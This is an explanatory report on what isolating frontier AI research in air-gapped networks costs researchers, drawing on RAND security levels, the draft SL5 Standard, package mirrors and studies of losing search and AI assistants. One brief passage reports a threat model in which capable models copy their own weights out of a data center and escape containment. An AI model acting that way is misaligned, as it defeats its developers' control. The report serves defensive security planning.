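# What working inside isolated compute environments costs AI researchers and their organizations

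## What does it mean to do research in an isolated compute environment?

An isolated compute environment is a group of computers with no connections to the outside, or only tightly restricted ones. Weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies have used such environments for decades, but frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, mostly have not. Their researchers write code on laptops, download software from public websites, ask AI assistants on other companies' servers for help, and check on experiments from home. Security specialists now propose moving part of this work onto isolated networks, and some would move the researchers there as well.

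The strictest form of isolation is the air gap, in which a system has no connection to outside networks and data crosses only by deliberate, controlled transfer. Egress control is milder, blocking outgoing connections unless someone has approved them, but it still disrupts a lot. A practitioner writing on the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) suggests running a team's existing AI software with all outgoing connections blocked by default to see what breaks. Possible failures include model downloads from a public repository, the hosted service that monitors prompts, the chat alert sent when a test score drops, and a script that a software package runs during installation. This is one person's advice, not a survey, but it shows how many outside calls an ordinary AI system makes without anyone thinking about them.

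Organizations that need both protected and ordinary computers often split work between two networks, which staff call the high side (more protected) and the low side (less protected). Moving a file between them through review or filtering is called a cross-domain transfer. In the United States, work with certain classified intelligence takes place in a SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility), a room or building the government has accredited for that purpose.

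### What a developer would be protecting

Isolated compute environments are usually meant to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that encode what it can do. RAND (2024), the American research organization, focused its report on weights because they hold the results of all the expensive work of making a model. Training compute for GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and for Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only some computing power and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. These prices are old, but the argument depends mainly on the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running a stolen one. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centers and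 weights, added that thieves could also remove the developer's safety training.

Model weights are easier to protect because they are large. RAND put frontier models in the terabytes, so a developer can keep them in a few places and watch for bulk copying. Research ideas lack this protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, examined the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. Such techniques halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some can be conveyed in a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

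Thiergart argued that developers should also treat very capable models as a new type of insider that might copy themselves out of the data center. She did not think any containment could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, only that it could delay its escape.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report grades security by the attacker a system can withstand. Security Level 1 (SL1) can likely stop amateurs, and SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attempts by professional hackers. SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies. SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the few most capable states. The levels and the measures listed for each are based on interviews with 32 experts and a literature review, so they reflect informed judgment about what would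 work.

In 2025 Thiergart guessed, based on her own contacts, that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3. Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. One reason is the internet connection. SecurityWeek's coverage of the 2024 report highlighted RAND's judgment that nobody can yet protect models that interact with the internet from the strongest attackers, and its call for completely isolated networks.

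Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the five levels from weights to research ideas, also considered how each level affects work. In their account, the first two levels affect it little, level 3 brings noticeable constraints, and levels 4 and 5 probably reshape how the organization operates.

### Isolating the model and isolating the staff

People use "isolation" for two arrangements that feel very different to a researcher. Under model isolation, models in training or testing cannot reach the live internet, but staff still connect to the systems from ordinary offices or homes. For example, an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, might be trained to repair software in a sealed environment, where it installs packages from an offline copy of the live source. The engineer in charge can work from home with a browser and a video call open. Some developers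 isolated their models this way in 2026.

Under staff isolation, researchers too must work inside the isolated network, in approved rooms and on approved machines. An engineer supervising an agent, for example, must work from a terminal in a windowless room and cannot see the training run from anywhere else.

Staff isolation causes most of the burden on people. Model isolation also creates work, because someone has to build the offline copies and keep them up to date, but engineers keep their own tools and can choose where to work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' comparison of weights and ideas supports this, since guarding something spread across people, conversations and documents takes broader restrictions on daily work than guarding one central file. A developer worried only about its models getting out can get much of the protection it needs from model isolation, but one that wants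 to keep its methods from a foreign intelligence service will end up restricting its staff.

### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is the most detailed public design for a frontier laboratory under staff isolation. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that aims to let American laboratories activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Security officers from OpenAI and Anthropic are among the contributors, though this does not imply endorsement. The standard is a preliminary draft and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so it leaves open much of what a researcher would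 have at her desk.

The outer layer is the SL5 Network, which handles development, training and internal use of models and has no connection to any external network. It can include several data centers and city offices, such as one in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links that pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. This partly addresses a problem Thiergart had raised in her talk, that frontier engineers do not want to move to the desert to live beside a data center.

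Weight Enclaves inside the network hold the protected models and all work that uses their weights directly: training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning (further training for a purpose) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations). Each enclave stays within one facility. Only code that has passed testing and is cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may program interactively.

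A hardware limit also caps how fast data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a limit, but if it were one megabit per second, for example, a two-terabyte set of weights would take about six months to leak, while text could still leave at about 20,000 words a second. Everyone outside the enclave shares that bandwidth, however, and the draft suggests saving some of it by stripping the model's reasoning text from its answers. Researchers who study that reasoning would lose the data they need.

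The rules are looser outside the enclaves, where people and models can prototype quickly and run code that humans have not fully reviewed, as long as it runs in confined machines with limited privileges.

All access to the network happens in Red Zones, which are rooms built to an applicable part of the American SCIF rules. They have no windows unless a safety code requires them, and no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video calls. People enter through a vestibule with interlocking doors. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and anyone below the highest of five vetting tiers needs a constant escort. Read literally, the escort rule would apply to most research staff even at their own desks, so it is one of the rules more likely to be revised. Black Zones, areas with no network path to protected information, may occupy the same building. Data from outside first goes to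 a separate staging area for automated screening, and people then review anything flagged. The draft acknowledges that reliably detecting malicious content is an unsolved research problem.

### One working day, twice

This comparison is about an invented researcher who fine-tunes a protected model and sometimes examines its internals. Her day in the isolated environment follows the draft Standard, with ordinary guesses for details the draft doesn't cover.

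| Time | Ordinary day | Same day under staff isolation | Where time goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:30, at home | Her phone shows that a training run crashed at 2 a.m., and she restarts it. | She cannot see the run. | The machines stand idle until she arrives, unless a night operator steps in. |
| 9:00, arrival | She opens her laptop. | She leaves her phone outside, passes the vestibule and, if she is first, waits for a second authorized person. | Some minutes, and more at each later exit and return. |
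| 9:30, a bug | She pastes the error into an outside AI assistant and searches a forum. | She asks a model inside the network, if there is one. For the forum she walks to a connected computer in a Black Zone. | The walk, and reconstructing what she read. |
| 11:00, a new software package | She installs it in seconds. | She requests it, and it goes to staging and screening. | The queue, which grows if a person has to review the package. |
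| 1:00, inside the model | She tries twenty small variations in a live coding session. | She writes a script and submits it for testing and signing. | A wait for each variation, or the effort of planning all twenty in advance. |
| 3:00, a colleague in another city | They talk on video for ten minutes. | They type messages over the isolated network. | A slower exchange, or none. |
| 9:00, an idea at home | She starts a test from the sofa. | She waits for the morning. | A night. |

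Money can reduce some of the problems in the table more than others. Operators on duty at night could restart the crashed run. The lack of an outside AI assistant may matter little to a laboratory that builds good ones, since Thiergart and colleagues expect protected models to write and run experiments inside the network. Similarly, the level 4 measures listed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule out only AI code assistants that do not run locally.

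The signing queue is harder to shorten by spending money. It doesn't affect people who only need answers from the model, because the draft allows queries from outside the enclave. Researchers who change training code or study the weights have to wait in it for every attempt. That lengthens their iteration time, the time from having an idea for an experiment to having a result that shapes the next one. For them, the queue is probably the largest burden in the table.

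### Four kinds of cost

The table shows, among other things, that individual researchers work more slowly. A researcher spends more effort on the same task because she has to walk to get information or write by hand what a tool would have written.

A researcher can do other work while a package is being screened or a script is waiting to be signed, so an hour of waiting may take up less than an hour of her working time. The wait still delays the result, and a team whose next decision depends on that result is held up for the full hour.

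The pool of staff also shrinks, because some people could not pass the vetting, some would not accept the rooms and hours, and some would take a job elsewhere. Thiergart stressed in her talk that non-citizens make up a very large share of technical staff at American laboratories and that government clearance is too slow for the industry. She described her staffing figures as informal.

Finally, researchers exchange fewer ideas. High-security organizations practice compartmentalization, which means each person learns only what their own task requires. At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would let nobody work in more than one compartment. They call this particularly hard for AI research, where people often need to combine insights from several areas. Thiergart expected compartmentalization as extreme as that of most classified American programs to bring "prohibitive productivity costs".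 This is a forecast, but Thiergart designs this kind of security and has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much it slows work.

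## What does machine learning research take from the internet?

Suppose the invented researcher wants to try a training method that a university group published this week. She reads the paper on a public preprint site and follows its link to the code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software. Her computer downloads the packages the code needs. She also downloads a public model to compare with her own and a dataset to test both on. When the run fails, she searches for the error message and checks the documentation. A tracking service charts the run as it goes, and she sends one chart to colleagues by chat. Then she writes to the paper's first author about a setting the paper leaves out.

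Under model isolation, a researcher can still use all of these internet resources from her laptop, and only her training jobs need offline copies. Under staff isolation, she needs a substitute for each resource.

| What she uses | Does an offline copy replace it? | What she still loses |
|---|---|---|
| Software packages | Mostly | The newest versions, and packages that download more files during installation |
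| Public models | Mostly | Recent releases, and models that their owners offer only as an online service |
| Datasets | Mostly | Collections too large to copy on the off chance, data under restrictive licences, and data that changes daily |
| Papers | Mostly | This week's papers, and journals whose licences forbid bulk copying |
| Documentation | Fully, if it matches the software version | Very little |
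| Web search | Partly | Every page that nobody thought to copy |
| Code hosting | Fully for her team's code, partly for other people's | Recent changes, and the chance to ask the maintainers a question |
| Experiment tracking | Fully, on a server inside the network | A look at the run from home |
| Chat | Fully with colleagues on the network, not at all with outsiders | The paper's author |

These ratings are judgments from how each resource works, not measurements. Most of the measured evidence concerns packages and search.

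### Packages and how often they change

Python is the main programming language of machine learning, and its users download most of their packages from PyPI, a public collection. *PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) reports that the collection holds 627,810 projects and takes up 27 terabytes. That would fit on a few large hard drives, so size is no obstacle to copying all of it.

A single project uses a tiny part of this, but it installs more packages than its author lists. According to *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025), PyPI projects directly require an average of 4.2 packages. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites an estimate, from ten package collections for different languages and platforms, that each directly required package brings in a median of 8 to 10 more. These figures suggest that an ordinary Python project installs around 40 packages, or fewer where several of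 them need the same one. Machine learning projects probably need more, since practitioners surveyed for *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025) described large sets of dependencies, many of them specific to the hardware.

Dependency chains can also be long. Mahon and colleagues found a package whose 49 dependencies ran 22 levels deep. If one package near the bottom is missing from the offline copy, the whole installation fails, and the researcher may find the gaps one error message at a time.

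Most projects rely on a small set of common software. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024) covered 2,928 systems, of which 78% used PyTorch, a library for building and training neural networks. Projects also install some software they don't need. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) examined 15 ready-made software bundles for machine learning and found that unneeded software made up as much as 80% of some bundles. A modest, well-chosen copy of the software available online would therefore cover most routine work.

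A local copy of public packages and models would need regular updates, though more for packages than for models. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 open-source projects that use public models. The projects changed which models they used between consecutive releases in 406 of 2,814 cases, or about 14%, and changed their software libraries about three times as often. They tended to add models and keep the old ones. Some added a model only to test another, which is also a common reason for a research team to want one. A research team that compares its work with every new public model would need fresh copies much more often than these software projects.

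For research on sensitive data, *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (2019) recommends that environments at a middle tier of sensitivity have no internet access and use a package copy at most six weeks old, with a fast track for critical security updates. At stricter tiers, it recommends that the copy hold only approved software. Many programmers would hardly notice a six-week delay. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* cites a study in which 81% of projects kept outdated dependencies even after security warnings.

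Researchers at the frontier of a field are more likely to find software missing, because the tools they want are new. *Nix to the Rescue for a Reproducible HPC-AI Software Stack* (2026) describes this problem on a connected machine. The team built AI software from the package collection for Nix, a package manager. The collection covered mature machine learning packages well and newer ones less well, so the team had to package some of the missing software itself. In an isolated environment with a similar collection, our researcher would probably find PyTorch at once but have to wait for code published this week.

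A frozen copy has some advantages too. Mahon and colleagues point out that a working package can break when someone updates one of its dependencies, which cannot happen while the copy stays the same. Old packages also disappear from the live source. *Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI* (2023) found that PyPI no longer carried 13 of the 678 deep learning packages in its sample. An old experiment might therefore be easier to repeat offline.

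### Offline mirrors on supercomputers

Some supercomputer users have worked this way for years. Many install software with Spack, which downloads the source code of a package and its dependencies and builds them on the machine. At sites without internet access, Spack can fetch the files from a mirror, a folder of stored copies. According to Spack's *Mirrors (mirrors.yaml)*, a user on a connected machine can copy to a mirror everything Spack has a checksum for, a chosen list of packages, or only what one project needs.

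Wilke (2019), in *Using Spack on an "air-gapped" system at the labs*, asked other users how to use Spack on a restricted laboratory system. He expected approval to take a week or a month for the first mirror and a few hours for small weekly updates. One user replied that he built his software on an open system and carried the files across "all the time". Another had kept a mirror in a previous job and said it worked very well. The replies show that the method can support ordinary work, though they came from a few volunteers on a mailing list, and people who had given up on mirrors would be less likely to answer.

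According to the same thread, mirrors fail for some packages because they download extra files during installation that are not in the mirror. One tool installs only a small starter program and fetches most of the rest when somebody first runs it, so it could appear to install correctly and then fail on first use. Sign-ins cause a similar problem. The documentation for spack-stack, a software collection built on Spack, warns that one installer requires the user to sign in online, which may not work on air-gapped systems, although spack-stack's developers had not yet encountered such a system.

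Long-lived connections to outside servers can fail even on machines with some internet access. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) compares three supercomputers. Snellius lets its computing nodes connect directly to the internet, and LUMI connects them through address translation. Frontier sends web traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server that drops long-lived connections. On a machine like Frontier, a download can succeed while a tool that needs a constant connection fails.

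Missing packages may become less of a burden as AI systems learn to prepare them. *LLMs as Packagers of HPC Software* (2025) introduces SpackIt, an AI system that writes installation recipes for the package manager Spack, and reports a test on 308 software projects. With the best setup, nearly 83% installed successfully, compared with 19.7% when a model wrote the recipe in one attempt without help. The projects were scientific software, mostly unlike a new machine learning library, and somebody still has to bring the source code into the isolated environment.

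### Time spent searching

Developers often search for answers, mostly on the public internet. In its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked professional developers how long they spend each day looking for answers to problems at work, including time spent asking colleagues and waiting for replies. More than 60% of about 29,000 respondents said over half an hour, and about a quarter said over an hour. When asked where they go first with a technical question, 55% named an ordinary public search engine, 15% an AI search tool, and 18.5% a coworker.

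These answers imply a rough average of 50 minutes of searching a day, if each group spent the time in the middle of its range and the top group spent two and a half hours. If 70% of that depended on the internet, in line with where people look first, the internet's share would be about 35 minutes. Isolation that doubled the time for each such search would add another 35 minutes, or about 7% of an eight-hour day. The doubling is a guess, and the survey is two years old and covers programmers in general. The estimate also leaves out the effect of answers that a researcher never finds.

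AI assistants have changed how people search, but people still need other sources. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), a survey about learning, only 1% of developers used AI alone. 58% combined it with technical documentation, 54% with search, forums and other online resources, and 50% with Stack Overflow, which has a commercial interest in that result. The documentation figure is good news for isolated teams because documentation is the easiest resource to copy in full.

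### When a service disappears

The best evidence on losing a search tool comes from China, where Google's search engine became unavailable in 2010 after a dispute over censorship and hacking. *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation* (Hussinger and Palladini, 2024) compares 1,141 economists at mainland universities with 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan, who kept access. The study uses economists because their work needs little equipment, so a change in access to information should show up clearly in their output. After Google left, the mainland economists' publications, adjusted for the number of co-authors, fell by about 28% relative to the comparison group, and citations fell by about 30%.

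Economists with foreign co-authors lost less, about 20% of their publications. Hussinger and Palladini conclude that the co-authors passed on information that the economists could no longer find themselves. Isolating staff would restrict contact with outsiders as well as cut off the web. A researcher who works in a compartment and cannot describe her problem to a friend at a university would lose much of this partial substitute for search.

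Economists in the top quarter by citations per paper before 2010 lost the most, 39.5% of their publications. That would be worrying for a laboratory that depends on a few exceptional people. The researchers found no effect among economists who had published in leading journals, but that group was very small and all its members had foreign co-authors, so it neither confirms nor refutes the result for the top quarter.

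The study is good evidence that search matters to research output, but weak evidence that an AI laboratory would see the same 28% fall, or any other particular percentage. The fall appeared in the first year, which is fast for a field with slow journals. Hussinger and Palladini suggest that economists needed Google to finish late revisions, but anything else that changed for mainland economists around 2010 would also affect the estimate. The simple comparison over time also suggests that the effect faded. Isolated researchers would have less access than the economists, who could still reach most websites and use Baidu, a Chinese search engine. But a laboratory could prepare a replacement in advance, while the economists lost Google without warning.

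Losing access to a search engine can also change what people work on. Zheng and Wang compared inventors in China with inventors in nearby countries and territories, and found that after China blocked Google, those in China drew on knowledge closer to what they already knew. An offline collection could have the same effect if a team fills it only with material it already uses.

Restrictions on code hosting provide less evidence. In 2019 GitHub limited some services for users in certain sanctioned places, and in 2021 it lifted the limits for some of them, including Iranians. Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities*, studied about 156,000 user profiles and found that affected developers came back once they could. They evidently still valued the site, but their return does not show how much work they lost while the limits applied.

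### Finding substitutes before the cut

Yonatan Cale, who spent about six years as a developer on an air-gapped network, thinks laboratories can reduce these losses by preparing early. His *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO* (chief information security officer) proposes explaining the purpose to employees, getting their agreement, then recording which domains (websites) they use and finding an alternative to each. The security team can rank these small projects and delegate them. Staff keep full access in the meantime, so if a substitute is inadequate, they can complain and go back to the live site while someone improves it. If the laboratory waited for an emergency, they would have to use whatever was ready.

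Cale gives only two domains, and calls them toy examples. Wikipedia is the easy one to replace, because the laboratory can download it. A copy some months old will usually have the formula or definition a researcher wants, so she loses almost nothing.

PyPI would come near the top of most laboratories' lists. The log would show which packages people install, and the team could test a copy of each with the internet switched off. That test would reveal which packages fetch more files later. New software would still arrive late, but the laboratory can control the delay by choosing how often to update the copy.

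GitHub is harder because one domain covers several activities. A server inside the network can host the team's own code, and copies of outside projects can include their full history, which Wilke also wanted for his restricted system. Neither helps a researcher who wants to ask a maintainer about a fault she has found in their code. She could write from a connected computer, if her employer allows her to describe the fault. Counting visits to GitHub would not show how many were for such conversations, so the team would have to ask people what they were doing there.

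To replace Stack Overflow, the laboratory could store old questions and answers and offer an AI model inside the network for other questions. The model would probably handle common errors well. But in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), about 35% of developers said that at least some of their visits came from problems with AI tools. An internal model is a poor replacement for those visits, and a stored copy has no answers about software released after the copy was made.

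Cale's other example is social media. He suggests buying some employees a computer for personal use and seeing whether they like it. This should work for messages to friends, though employees would have to walk to the other machine. It works less well for researchers who first hear about new papers from other people's posts, because they don't know in advance what to look for. Someone reading a log of domains would probably count those visits as leisure.

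## How much does it cost to lose external AI assistants?

The loss depends mainly on whether an organization can run a good model inside the isolated network. A frontier developer can, and would probably lose little beyond other companies' models and live web search. An organization with no model inside might finish a fifth to a third less software, judging by how much teams gained when they adopted AI tools. The loss in research is harder to estimate, because researchers also choose problems, wait for training runs and interpret results.

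### What researchers would lose

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. AI systems can help with all of these, but the evidence is strongest for designing experiments, which includes writing and debugging code. Chan and colleagues note that there is limited data on how well AI systems help to monitor training runs. They also cite an early experiment in which AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks.

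A researcher keeps all her assistants under model isolation, but under staff isolation she loses hosted coding agents first. The agent program runs on her machine, but the model that directs it runs on the vendor's servers, so every step sends some of her code or an error message to the vendor and returns an instruction. Without that connection, the program works only if she can switch it to a model inside the network.

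A researcher also loses other companies' models, which she may use for a second opinion when her usual assistant is stuck. If her work involves comparing her own model with a competitor's, she has to run the competitor's model on a connected computer. An assistant inside the network can search only offline copies of outside material.

### Trials with and without AI

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial in early 2025. Programmers listed tasks they already meant to do in their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. *IACDM* (2026), a paper on methods for programming with AI, summarizes the results. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, mainly using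 the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They forecast that AI would make them 24% faster and afterwards thought it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when allowed to use it.

If that still held, losing AI assistants to isolation would not slow these developers down and might even speed them up. But the models are now several generations old, and the estimate was very uncertain even then, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The trial's more lasting lesson is that programmers can misjudge how much AI affects their speed, and even whether it makes them faster or slower.

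METR (2026) described a follow-up in February 2026 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers from the original trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, and calls the data an unreliable signal, because developers avoided working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

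METR offered to pay developers for work they chose themselves, but some declined because they would have had to do half of it without AI. This suggests that some staff may object to an isolated environment with no assistant, where they would have to do all their work without AI.

### Gains inside companies

Most newer evidence consists of pull request counts from companies that adopted AI tools. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer proposes and colleagues merge into the project if they accept it.

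In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

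Some of that growth might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months for other developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same. In their main estimate, AI raised output by 46% at April 2026 rates of use. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company had placed no limits on AI spending, so they suggest reading their results as an upper bound for the industry.

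Developers gained only about 12% when they started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came as they used it more over the following months. The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones. Research code at an AI laboratory is mostly new, which suggests the larger figure applies, though newer repositories also used more modern technology.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. Those who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that work from a text terminal, merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Microsoft's engineers had already used older AI tools for several years, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to those tools. Losing every AI tool would probably reduce their output more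 than losing the agents alone.

### From more code to finished software

More pull requests do not mean equally more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group would include few unidentified AI users. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, interactive agents and unattended agents) made 180% more commits (saved changes to code), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that people install). In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but total use of them did not.

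Reversing a percentage gain produces a smaller percentage loss, because the loss is measured from a higher level. A team that goes from 100 pull requests to 146 and back gains 46%, then loses 32%. The table applies this conversion to the field studies.

| Study | Measure | Gain with AI | Loss if removal exactly undid the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Pull requests | 46% | 32% |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Merged pull requests | 24% | 19% |
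| Demirer and colleagues | Commits | 180% | 64% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Releases | 30% | 23% |

Releases are the closest of these to a finished result, so 23% is probably a better guide to the loss than 64%. But software releases are a poor measure of research findings. A researcher may run experiment code once and never release it, so she might keep more of the gain from fast coding than these developers did. She might keep less if she spends most of the week waiting for computers.

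Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of software production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work of checking and releasing it. For example, if code and human effort count equally in a stage, its output is proportional to (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3), where c is the amount of code and h is the human effort. Starting from c = h, doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

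If a team already spends days waiting in the draft SL5 Standard's signing queue, writing code faster adds little to its output, so it loses less by giving up an assistant than the table suggests. Teams that work outside the Weight Enclaves would lose more.

### When access suddenly ended

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and lifted the ban about four weeks later. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian developers on GitHub fell by around 50% in the first two business days. The figure covers only releases, which most developers make rarely, and only users who listed a company or other organization on their profile. Total activity did not change systematically, and releases recovered within days.

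Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It compares four working days before the ban with four after it and finds no significant overall effect on output, though Italian users closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two business days without ChatGPT, possibly because the chatbot had been giving them code with errors they could not easily spot.

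Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over four months, with 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal. They found that when developers lost ChatGPT, their productivity fell by 6.4% and they took up fewer new programming languages. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more. Less experienced developers' productivity depended most on ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with Kreitmeir and Raschky's result. Four months is a better match than four days for isolation, which would last for years, and four days is very short for software work.

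Neither study provides much evidence about today's tools. At the time of the ban, ChatGPT was four months old, programmers copied its answers by hand, and they could still use GitHub Copilot and other chatbots. If losing that chatbot cost 6.4%, losing every current agent would almost certainly cost more.

More recent evidence on sudden loss is thin. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* repeats a startup founder's claim, but nobody measured the drop. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, who worked without AI models for four days and kept diaries. Some put tasks off until the study ended, and some accepted lower quality in their writing. They also felt that they understood their work better and that it was more their own. Two found asking people more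 helpful than asking a model, although participants had worried about being a burden. The study is too small and short to show how much output would fall, but the delays suggest that a short trial could mislead a laboratory, because people can postpone a hard task for four days but not for a year.

### Why the loss may differ from the gain

The table assumes that people go back to working as they did before AI, but they may not be able to. One participant in the study by Oh and colleagues, a junior developer, described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug" after a long habit of copying between his code and the model. Suppose AI had doubled the amount of code a team wrote. Under the illustrative formula above, losing the AI would reduce the team's output by 17% from its peak if its members wrote as much code as they did before AI, and by 28% if they were out of practice and wrote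 a fifth less than that. Extra human effort can't easily make up for the missing code.

Companies also reorganize around the tools. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. Only about 21% got a written comment from a human. If this company suddenly lost its AI tools, its engineers would have to go back to writing the code and reviewing all of it themselves. They would also have to maintain a lot of code that no colleague had looked at closely. For the first few months, the loss could easily exceed the original gain.

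Some of the loss would fade as people relearned old skills, and a few habits might improve. People can also keep using techniques they learned from an assistant.

Workarounds can make the measured losses smaller than those from a complete cut. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Italian searches for VPNs, services that can make a user appear to be in another country, and they suggest treating their estimates as a lower bound. Bonabi and colleagues tested for workarounds and think these made little difference. A VPN would not help on an air-gapped network.

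Researchers could still find less direct ways around the rules. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* says many employees use free public AI tools even where company policy forbids it. Someone without a good assistant at her desk might describe a problem from memory to one on her phone at home. She would get some of her productivity back but might give away a valuable research idea. A weak internal assistant could therefore undermine the protection staff isolation is meant to provide.

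### Developers that can bring their own model

A frontier developer can avoid most of this loss. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is a strong one, because much of the gain in code disappears before release in Demirer and colleagues' data.

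Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, studied the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. These time estimates are also rough, because AI models made them. In both cases the engineers presumably relied mostly on their own company's models, which the company could also run inside an isolated network.

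To keep the gain, the developer would have to install the model, the agent software and enough computing power to serve everyone. The computing need not be expensive by the standards of these companies. At the company that He and colleagues studied, Claude Code cost $856 per developer per month by April 2026. At that rate, a thousand researchers would cost about $10 million a year. Frontier researchers probably use much more, but even ten times as much would be not far above what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, and developers have since spent far more on models. Computing capacity may be the harder problem, since chips that run assistants inside the network are not available for experiments there.

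The staff would still lose outside tools that some of them prefer. Microsoft has tried something similar. Shortly after Murphy-Hill and colleagues' data ended on 29 April 2026, it told most engineers internally that they would lose Claude Code in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI, which belongs to its subsidiary GitHub. The researchers ended their data collection before the change because it would have distorted their results. Comparing the same engineers before and after the switch would be one of the best available guides to what a frontier developer would lose by keeping only its own tools.

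An internal assistant also has to attract users. At Microsoft, engineers' odds of trying Copilot CLI were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager already used it. In a laboratory divided into small compartments, people would have fewer chances to see colleagues use an assistant well.

### Organizations that depend on open-weight models

University groups, government laboratories and smaller companies usually have no frontier model of their own, but they can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They can copy the files into an isolated network once, and no data has to leave. These models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, and the organization's own review and installation add to the delay.

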